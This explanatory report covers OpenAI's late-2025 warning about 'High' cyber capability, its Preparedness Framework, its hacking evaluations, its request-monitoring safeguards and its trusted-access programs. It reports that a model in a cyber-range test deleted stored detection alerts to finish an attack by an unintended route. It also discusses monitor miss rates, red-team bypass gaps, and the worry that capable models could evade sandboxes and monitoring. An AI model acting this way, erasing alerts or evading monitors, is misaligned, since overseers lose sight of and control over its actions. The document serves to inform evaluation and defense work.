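# OpenAI's December 2025 warning that its next models could reach "High" cyber capability

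## What OpenAI announced and what "High" means

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, that it would plan and test on the assumption that each of its new AI models could reach a "High" level of cybersecurity capability. High is the second-highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the policy under which OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need. OpenAI cited a rise in its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises, from 27% in August to 76% in November. Most of the post described countermeasures, including safeguards against misuse, a program to give qualifying defenders wider access, and an advisory council.

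Attackers and defenders look for software vulnerabilities in much the same way, so knowing how to find them is dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defense. OpenAI therefore argued that it could not rely on any single kind of safeguard, such as restricting what its models know. A model that knew nothing about breaking into systems would be of little use to the people who protect them.

The post also mentioned zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The maker has had zero days to fix such a flaw, so no patch exists, and even an organization that installs every update on time remains vulnerable.

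### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The December 2025 warning was based on the April version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

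Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the April revision, explains that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could introduce unprecedented new ones. The same revision dropped the older labels "low" and "medium", which had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. Calling High the "second-highest level" is therefore accurate but can mislead, because High is also the lowest level and the first at which OpenAI owes the public special safeguards.

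In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is anything that limits how many attacks a criminal group or a state can run, and the supply of skilled people is an obvious candidate. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately closed off the easy ways in. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

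Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model with strong security controls during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against it doing harm of its own accord before using it at large scale inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that the company depends on to manage every other risk.

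The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reviews the test results and recommends whether to treat a model as having reached a capability level. Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. The group can then ask for slower work, such as probing by human experts. It judges all the evidence together rather than relying on a single score. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group, which the policy says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

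Under the framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, which is the same test that a High model has to pass. Critical also adds an obligation during development. Whether or not it plans a release, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text set out no such standard. The news site Axios, which received the December announcement before other outlets, described Critical in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. The framework contains no ban on release, but the description was reasonable in December 2025 and if anything too mild, because without a standard OpenAI would have had to halt development as well.

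That rule did not hold. In September 2026 OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### The warning and the headlines

In the central sentence of the December post, OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. OpenAI was committing to prepare for that possibility, without estimating its probability or claiming that any existing model had reached High. Just before those words, it went a little further and said it expected upcoming models to continue on the same trajectory.

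The headlines were less careful than OpenAI's statement. Axios's headline said new models "likely pose" a high risk, though the article quoted OpenAI's full sentence further down. The Reuters headline, *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, had no qualifier, but the article opened with "could pose" (Babu, 2025). Bloomberg's short item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), stayed closest to OpenAI's wording, with "Planning as Though" in its headline.

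All three headlines also put "risk" where OpenAI had put "capability". Capability is what a model can do for a determined attacker, and OpenAI aims to measure it on versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds. Risk also depends on the safeguards around the model and on who gets to use it. A model can therefore be High in capability while OpenAI judges the remaining risk low enough for release, and the whole framework depends on this being possible. OpenAI has blurred the distinction too, writing in November 2025 that it was treating a model as "High risk" in biology. The worst misreading was in the American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, where *ChatGPT creator warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in newer AI models* turned a warning about models that are good at hacking into a warning that ChatGPT itself might be easy to hack.

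One day after the post, OpenAI published the system card for its next model, GPT-5.2, which is the safety document that accompanies the release. OpenAI reported there that GPT-5.2 models "do not have a plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity. This finding is compatible with the post because OpenAI made it after testing the models, whereas the post described an assumption made before testing.

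OpenAI's December post gave no date for the first High model and, as Axios pointed out, named no model or type of model that might qualify. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published three weeks earlier, came closest to giving a date. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the coding model that scored the 76%, fell short of High, but it expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". This forecast was firmer than anything in the December post. Axios's "likely" was therefore a fair description of what OpenAI believed, though not of what the post said.

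OpenAI had also begun preparing before December. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), its launch announcement for the same model, the company wrote that it was "taking steps to prepare for High capability on Cybersecurity". The Safety Advisory Group had recommended harder cyber tests and faster investment in safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI has to begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. The December post contained little about the models themselves that was not in the November documents, but it described the countermeasures in more detail and reached a much larger audience.

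### The precedent in biology

OpenAI had made a very similar announcement about biology six months earlier. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, it said it expected upcoming models to "reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". In that field, High means that a model could give novices with only basic relevant training meaningful help, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. This wording was firmer than December's because OpenAI was predicting that its models would reach High, whereas in December it wrote only "as though each new model could reach" that level.

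About a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Fortune (2025) the same account. Axios later wrote that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate" High, which is slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI applied the High safeguards without having shown that the model met the definition.

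In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and again said it lacked definitive evidence. Treating a model as High when the evidence is unclear is cautious and seems sensible. But it means that a "High" label can mean either that a model has demonstrated the ability or that OpenAI couldn't rule it out, and the two support different conclusions about how far the technology has come.

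OpenAI clearly used the biology warning as a template. The December post repeats the warning's description of red teamers (experts the company asks to break its safeguards) almost word for word. In August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it cited June 2025 as its example of how the framework should work.

### Two definitions of High

OpenAI's plain-language description of High in the December cybersecurity post departs from its framework, though the description in the biology post stayed close to it. The framework gives two examples of how a model might remove the bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and the December post gives two conditions that differ from both.

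| | Framework (April 2025) | Post (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out attacks | Automates operations from end to end against "reasonably hardened" targets | Meaningfully assists complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites, aimed at real-world effects |
| Exploiting flaws | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Develops working zero-day remote exploits against "well-defended" systems |

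The framework's bar for carrying out attacks is higher than the post's, because the framework requires automation and the post requires only help. For example, a model could help an expert intruder by writing tools, reading stolen configuration files and suggesting how to move between machines without setting off alarms, yet lose track of the task within an hour when left alone and be unable to find and exploit flaws unaided. This model would be High under the post's wording, provided that the intrusion is serious and the help is meaningful, but it would match neither of the framework's examples.

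The post's zero-day condition is stricter than the framework's second example, which also covers software flaws. The post requires a new exploit that works remotely against a well-defended system, while the framework requires only that the model automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. Suppose a model could, on its own, discover new flaws in a neglected web program used by thousands of small firms and break in through them. It would plausibly meet the framework's example but not the post's condition, because those firms are not well defended.

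OpenAI introduced the framework's two examples with the word "including", so they do not exhaust the definition. The test is whether the model removes a bottleneck. If skilled labor is the bottleneck, and the model lets one expert do the work of twenty, then the intruder's assistant might still be High under the framework. The post rules this out, because OpenAI wrote there that by High "we mean" models that can do one thing or the other.

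In practice, OpenAI seems to have treated its own list as exhaustive. It recorded a November 2025 recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group to explore whether OpenAI should consider other avenues for evaluating cyber harm "than the two currently described" in the framework. The group would have had less reason to recommend this if it already felt free to go beyond those two.

The framework's definition formally governs, since the post refers to High "as measured by our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI has not acknowledged that the two versions differ. The GPT-5.2 card gives both, joined by "Concretely, this means", as if the second spelled out the first. The GPT-5.2-Codex card, published a week later, gives only the framework's version.

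All of these cards also contain a short analysis that leans toward automation. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end toward a goal, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. The intruder's assistant lacks the second and probably the third. The expert could supply whatever the model lacks, as human attackers always have, and the post's phrase "meaningfully assist" appears to allow for that. OpenAI nonetheless built its tests around the three skills and held that a model must excel on all of those tests before it can count as High.

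## The test results behind the warning and the first model treated as High

The 27% and 76% in the December post are scores on one of three tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model might have High cybersecurity capability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored the 76%, which was below the threshold OpenAI had set for potentially High capability, and it also fell short on a second test. On 5 February 2026, 57 days after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed all three tests and was the first model OpenAI treated as High.

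### How OpenAI scores the hacking exercises

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI uses publicly available challenges, which an in-house expert sorts by the skill they require, and it now reports results only for the professional level. Each challenge at that level requires at least two linked exploitation steps and can't be solved by copying a textbook example. Some involve attacking a web application over a network, while others involve reverse-engineering a program to find its weakness or breaking a poorly designed cipher. The model can run commands on a Linux machine that has common hacking tools installed. Because the challenges are public, written solutions to some of them may be in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

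OpenAI has the model attempt each challenge 16 times and reports a figure known as pass@12. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard way to estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeeded, is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 16 attempts, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12. If the model solved a challenge once, 455 of those choices (25%) contain no success, so the challenge scores 75%. If it solved the challenge twice, 91 choices (5%) contain no success, and the score is 95%. With five or more successes, at most 11 attempts failed, so every choice of 12 includes a success and the score is 100%.

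Under this formula, a model that solved every challenge exactly once in 16 tries would average 75%, almost what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored, while failing about 94% of the time. A model that always solved three quarters of the challenges and never solved the rest would also average 75%. The two would be very different tools for an attacker, but readers can't tell them apart from the published percentage.

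OpenAI does not explain exactly how it calculates the figure, which it describes as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If that means picking the 12 most successful attempts out of 16, a single success would earn 100%, making the score even more generous. Either way, the test measures whether a model can ever solve a challenge and gives little idea of how reliably it does so.

### Where the rise from 27% to 76% came from

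A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hacking fills this window quickly because the model has to try many approaches and read the long logs each one produces. With compaction, the model summarizes its earlier work and continues in a fresh window. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to do this natively, and it could use up to 10 windows in the cyber tests. OpenAI said the resulting ability to stay on long tasks was one of the main causes of the improvement.

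GPT-5 came out three months earlier and had no such training, so the gap between the two models' scores reflects working method as well as hacking skill. The challenges probably stayed the same, since the last overhaul OpenAI lists was in July 2025, a month before GPT-5's release. OpenAI's December post compares the two percentages without mentioning compaction or saying whether both models had the same number of attempts and the same working time.

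But compaction can't account for the whole rise. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a sharp jump on this test with GPT-5-Codex, a coding model that came between the two and preceded the compaction training. The part of the rise that compaction does explain is still real, because anyone who uses the model, including an attacker, gets compaction with it. The 76% is a fair measure of what the whole system could do, but it doesn't show that the model's knowledge of hacking nearly tripled in three months.

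Outside testing found much less change. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 41 of its own hacking challenges, and OpenAI published the results in November. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular therefore rated the newer model as similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker, and concluded that it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. But Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, and OpenAI noted that using it more fully could have raised the scores.

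METR, another independent evaluator, also had the compaction tools but did not find that the model did significantly better with them. However, METR was testing general autonomy, and its tasks may not fill a context window the way hacking tasks do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have taken the problem seriously, because it recommended continuing to make sure that third-party tests bring out a model's full abilities.

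### The other two tests

CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 challenges in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of them because it had trouble moving the rest to its own systems. It gave the model only a general description of the task, with no hint about the flaw and no access to the application's source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI scored the test by pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, to measure consistency. This is much stricter than pass@12, which requires only one success in 12 attempts. Consistency matters to an attacker who runs thousands of operations, because even occasional errors, if they recur, cost money and can give the attack away. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws fairly straightforward, so a model fit for attacks at scale should seldom miss one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max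 did better than earlier models but still made too many mistakes for High.

A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which the model receives a broad goal and must plan and carry out a multi-step attack. One scenario begins with a vulnerable web application, from which the model must steal valid credentials and then change access rules to reach other machines. A scenario counts as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight scenarios reported for it, including the four for which OpenAI also reported GPT-5's results, all of them failures. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partial credit on a seventh scenario because it got through using a misconfiguration the designers had not intended. It failed the eighth, where it had to control one machine through another over an unstable connection.

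The Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence and recommended against classifying the model as High. The range results support OpenAI's claim of real progress better than the CTF percentage does, because the range tests involve whole attacks. But the emulated networks had no defenders to notice an intruder, and they were tidier than real ones, which makes the right path easier to find.

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the models' ability to work for extended periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible, had prompted the warning. But he said such attacks are easier to defend against, and "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". This is consistent with how the tests were scored. If a model needs a dozen attempts to get in once, the failures leave traces, and a company that monitors its network has a good chance of seeing them.

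Matin's reassurance doesn't apply in every case, though. Many organizations don't monitor their networks closely. And an attacker looking for new flaws in open-source software can download a copy and attack it on their own computer, where no defender would see the failed attempts.

### The flaw in React

A case made public in the same week as the warning shows how a defender can carry out such a search. In early December 2025, the maintainers of React, a widely used library for building web pages, disclosed a critical flaw known as React2Shell. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, set out to reproduce and study it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents. According to OpenAI, MacPherson first asked the model to examine the patch and identify the flaw it repaired, then tried a larger volume of repeated prompts, but neither approach worked. MacPherson then guided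 the model through the steps a human researcher would take: setting up a local copy, reasoning about where an attacker might get in, and sending the system large amounts of malformed input. The copy behaved in unexpected ways, which led to a new discovery within a week of work.

OpenAI referred to "previously unknown vulnerabilities", in the plural, and introduced the story with the three flaws that React's maintainers published on 11 December. React (2025) credited MacPherson with one, which could expose an application's source code. It thanked two other researchers for reporting denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker knock a site offline. Vercel, which hosts many React applications, rated the source-code flaw as medium severity in its *React Server Components security update* and noted that none of the new flaws let an attacker run code on the server.

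The model helped an expert find a previously unknown flaw in important software before OpenAI issued its warning, since React's maintainers had confirmed the flaw by 6 December. It succeeded only after the expert supplied the method, having failed with a simple prompt. This is good evidence that the model was useful to an expert, but weak evidence that it could automate the discovery of serious flaws, as the framework's definition of High requires.

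### From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December 2025, eight days after the warning. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), it was the strongest model yet on the professional CTF challenges and slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench. It did worse than the older model on the cyber range, passing 73% of the eleven scenarios compared with 82%. OpenAI decided that it was not High, again because it lacked consistency.

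Irregular also tested this model, this time with compaction switched on. Although Irregular left out the easy challenges, the success rates were far higher than those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier: 79% versus 37% in simulated network attacks, and 80% versus 41% in finding and exploiting flaws. The success rate for evading detection rose only from 43% to 49%. OpenAI's own tests showed no comparable jump between the two models, so Irregular's fuller use of compaction probably explains much of the increase, and its November results probably understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do.

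Irregular also calculated that, counting failed attempts, each success in finding and exploiting a flaw cost an average of $5.90 in computing, and each successful network attack cost an average of $32.80. At those prices, if nobody is watching, an attacker can afford many retries.

But GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of CyScenarioBench, a harder Irregular test in which a model must plan a multi-stage attack, stay within constraints and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex treats this as a sign that the model could not reliably link single techniques into a full network compromise without human guidance.

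GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described it as the first model the company directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The table shows how the results changed, with the cyber-range figures recalculated on the 15 scenarios OpenAI was using by then.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
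|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF | 76% | Higher than 76% | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | 60% | 53% | 80% |
| CyScenarioBench | No result reported | None solved | None solved |
| Treated as High | No | No | Yes |

The CTF row should be read with caution because OpenAI published results that appear to conflict. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the new model matched GPT-5.2-Codex, but the launch announcement of the same day lists 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two documents are very unlikely to be reporting the same measurement, because 67.4% would put GPT-5.2-Codex below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76%, and OpenAI had said GPT-5.2-Codex was the stronger of the two on this test. The announcement probably used other challenges or another scoring method, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

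OpenAI ran each of CVE-Bench's 34 challenges three times, so the rise from 87% to 90% amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Yet OpenAI had given a lack of consistency as its reason for rating GPT-5.2-Codex below High. If the threshold did not change, it lay somewhere between 87% and 90%.

The cyber range provides better evidence of a change, although the jump from 53% to 80% is large partly because GPT-5.2-Codex had done poorly. GPT-5.3-Codex completed twelve scenarios, compared with nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. How it completed some of them is more informative than the total. In one scenario, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of that program elsewhere on the network, identify a weakness in it and exploit that weakness to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only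 when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them. It also completed the attack over an unstable connection, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed to do in November.

In a scenario with detection software, the model's first attempts set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key left in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and took the flag. The designers had not planned this route. After they closed it, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed, and OpenAI scored the scenario as a failure. This result gives some support to Matin's remark about defended environments, but the deleted alerts show that defenses can be badly set up.

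### Why OpenAI could not rule out High

OpenAI decides whether to treat a model as High using what it calls canary thresholds, which are minimum scores on each of three tests. It regards excelling on all three as necessary for High but not sufficient, so a model that misses any threshold is not High. A model that reaches all of them may or may not be High, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach them all, so OpenAI released it with the safeguards that High requires.

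The tests are insufficient because real attacks are harder. CTF challenges have scripted solutions and test isolated skills, so they leave out parts of running a campaign, such as deceiving employees or adapting to a defender. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in operating systems more relevant to serious operations. The cyber range comes closest to a real attack but lacks the active defenses of a hardened network.

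It is less clear that a model must score well on these tests to have High capability. A low score rules out High only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, and OpenAI later acknowledged in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that its evaluations show a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompting or longer runs might reveal more. Irregular's low scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much a test that makes little use of compaction can underestimate a model.

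OpenAI was more careful in some public statements than in others. In the system card, it wrote that it was "treating" the model as High, and in the launch announcement that it was "classifying" the model that way. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and wrote that it was the first model that "hits" High. The system card supports only the weakest wording, "treating."

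Irregular's results gave reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. The model scored 86% on simulated network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had said in December had no plausible chance of being High, scored 100% and 80% on the same categories. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so small gaps mean little, but the scores don't suggest a new level of ability. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex called the model "materially similar" to its predecessors. The model again completed no CyScenarioBench scenario. It often found a plausible way in, then lost track of the attack over later stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular interpreted the High label as a conservative way of deploying the model.

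The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, got more impressive results when its experts used the model to look for new bugs in open and closed software. OpenAI reported that the model was still producing novel results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. OpenAI did not give the number of bugs or their severity, so it's hard to tell how close this came to automating the discovery of serious flaws. But the results suggest that tests limited to 1,000 steps, like Irregular's, could miss some of the model's capabilities.

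In March 2026, a month after GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on CyScenarioBench. The model solved 5 of the 11 challenges, although only 11% of its attempts succeeded. It had done slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own tests, scoring 73% on the cyber range against 80%. The two sets of tests ranked the models in opposite orders, which is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few points on either. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High too, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The best argument against the label had been that the models failed at long, multi-stage attacks, but by then they no longer failed at all of them.

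## The safeguards and the trusted-access program

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell defense from attack by looking at a request, because "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to break in. Refusing all such requests would fail honest developers. Vetting users isn't enough, because a dishonest applicant can pass and a thief can take over an honest applicant's account. OpenAI therefore combined several safeguards, as it had promised in December, and launched them in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cyber capability.

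### How the system handles a request

OpenAI sorts cyber requests into three categories. Low-risk dual-use requests have a legitimate or educational purpose but could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual-use requests involve more powerful techniques, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, but stop short of doing damage. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or running malware on someone else's systems.

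OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful actions and to help fully with low-risk work. The system card is inconsistent about high-risk dual-use requests. OpenAI writes in one passage that it trains the model to complete dual-use requests, but in another that the model answers high-risk ones as helpfully as it can while leaving out the high-risk information.

Two other models check the conversation, including the commands the main model issues. A fast classifier checks whether the content relates to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then assigns flagged content to one of the three categories, if any applies. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cyber content, so up to 10% may never reach the second model.

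OpenAI may send a high-risk request to a less capable model. It also records strikes against each account, and human reviewers assess the user's apparent intent and the potential harm in some of the most serious cases. OpenAI can warn the user, invite them to apply for trusted access, restrict the account's cyber abilities, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one abusive person without cutting off the whole product.

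Under the trusted-access program in February, anyone logged in to an account had the advanced cyber abilities by default. Only people who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep those abilities. An attacker could therefore start work without showing identification, and OpenAI relied on noticing a pattern of high-risk use. This makes sense if the main danger is a long campaign, as OpenAI believes, but it offers less protection against someone who needs only one good exploit.

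### What the monitor's scores mean

OpenAI tested the second, slower monitor on deliberately hard cases. Some were on the border between low and high risk, and an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified others. Security experts labeled every example by hand. Recall is the share of risky content that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 100 risky items | Wrong, per 100 flags |
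|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 22 | 63 |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 11 | 76 |

OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. The monitor probably misses less in everyday use, where fewer people are trying to fool it. Its everyday precision is harder to guess, because precision also depends on how common risky requests are. If they are rare, even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms.

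The monitor flags some low-risk work by mistake, but many defenders are also flagged correctly. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, routinely make high-risk dual-use requests that the monitor should flag. The share of flagged users who mean no harm is therefore probably even higher than the precision figures suggest. OpenAI acknowledged that the system would flag valuable work and gave this as its reason for launching Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as the model.

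The miss rate is less alarming if an attacker has to make many risky requests. If each prompt independently had a 22% chance of getting past the monitor, five in a row would get through only about once in 1,850 tries. But the chances aren't independent, since an approach that fools the monitor once may well fool it again. Red teamers spent more than 3,500 hours testing the monitor and found gaps. OpenAI promised to fix them but did not consider them serious enough to delay the launch.

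The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI argued that bypassing them would be difficult, that anyone who succeeded would still face account monitoring, and that it could respond quickly to bypasses that became public. The argument about account monitoring is strong for a user who tricks only the main model but weaker for one who also tricks the monitor, because the monitor's flags trigger the account reviews.

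OpenAI later automated part of the search for such gaps. For GPT-5.6, it reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to look for tricks that work across many requests. It planned to continue the search after release.

All of these checks depend on the model staying on OpenAI's servers. A thief who copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without a monitor and try to train away its refusals. In December, OpenAI listed limits on staff access, controls on data leaving its systems and a program to detect insider threats. The February system card describes similar protections but gives no test results for them.

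### From an invite-only pilot to Daybreak

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI asked for applications to an invite-only trusted-access pilot. It sought security professionals with a record of responsibly disclosing flaws, and organizations with a clear professional use for the models. When the program launched in February, OpenAI opened it to people who verified their identity and kept a separate invite-only route to more permissive models.

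OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, announced more tiers and an expansion of the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. This is useful for studying malware, since its source code is rarely available. OpenAI gave the model first to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It also warned that it might restrict use where it could not see what customers were doing, for example under agreements not to retain their data.

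Anthropic, a rival AI company, restricted access more tightly at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organizations were getting its Mythos Preview model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted objective and increasingly automated checks.

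In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with React2Shell, the React flaw from December. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or the system flagged the conversation. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but declined to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do that too, but OpenAI reported a successful break-in only on a local test copy. The ordinary user in this example got much less access than the default OpenAI had described in February.

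GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly differed from GPT-5.5 in refusing less, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable. OpenAI placed the trusted-access program within Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative, and in August split it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks and exploit development. Red customers received GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained both to refuse less and to be better at some specialized tasks, such as finding zero-day flaws.

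OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and 2.0% with Blue access. Since OpenAI says Blue removes the system-level safeguards, the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals on this test. This suggests that the model would still usually refuse such requests from an attacker who got past the monitor. Blue was also almost useless for this kind of work, though the test does not cover the code review and incident response for which OpenAI recommends it.

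GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that it was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year and that OpenAI said it outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Only a small group of Red customers got it at first, and the rest were due to get it within weeks. The table shows the access rules OpenAI listed in late November 2026.

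| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organizations | Businesses and other organizations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialized cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

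An individual applicant for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI may still reject the application. Approval doesn't change how the Astra models, OpenAI's strongest general models, respond, and independent researchers can't normally apply for Red. OpenAI has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, and Shao reported that OpenAI was widening early tests. The program still falls short of the broad access through objective checks that OpenAI aimed for in April.

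### Aardvark, grants and the missing council

Aardvark, OpenAI's agent for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, was in private beta at the time of the warning. It became the first product in a line called Codex Security, and OpenAI released a wider preview under that name in early 2026. The agent studies a codebase, works out how someone might attack it, and tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment. It then proposes patches for a human to review. Testing matters because open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have little time to investigate false reports.

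OpenAI kept its promise to scan selected open-source projects for free, and by April 2026 it had reached more than 1,000 projects through a program called Codex for Open Source. Daybreak also includes Patch the Planet, an effort with the security company Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

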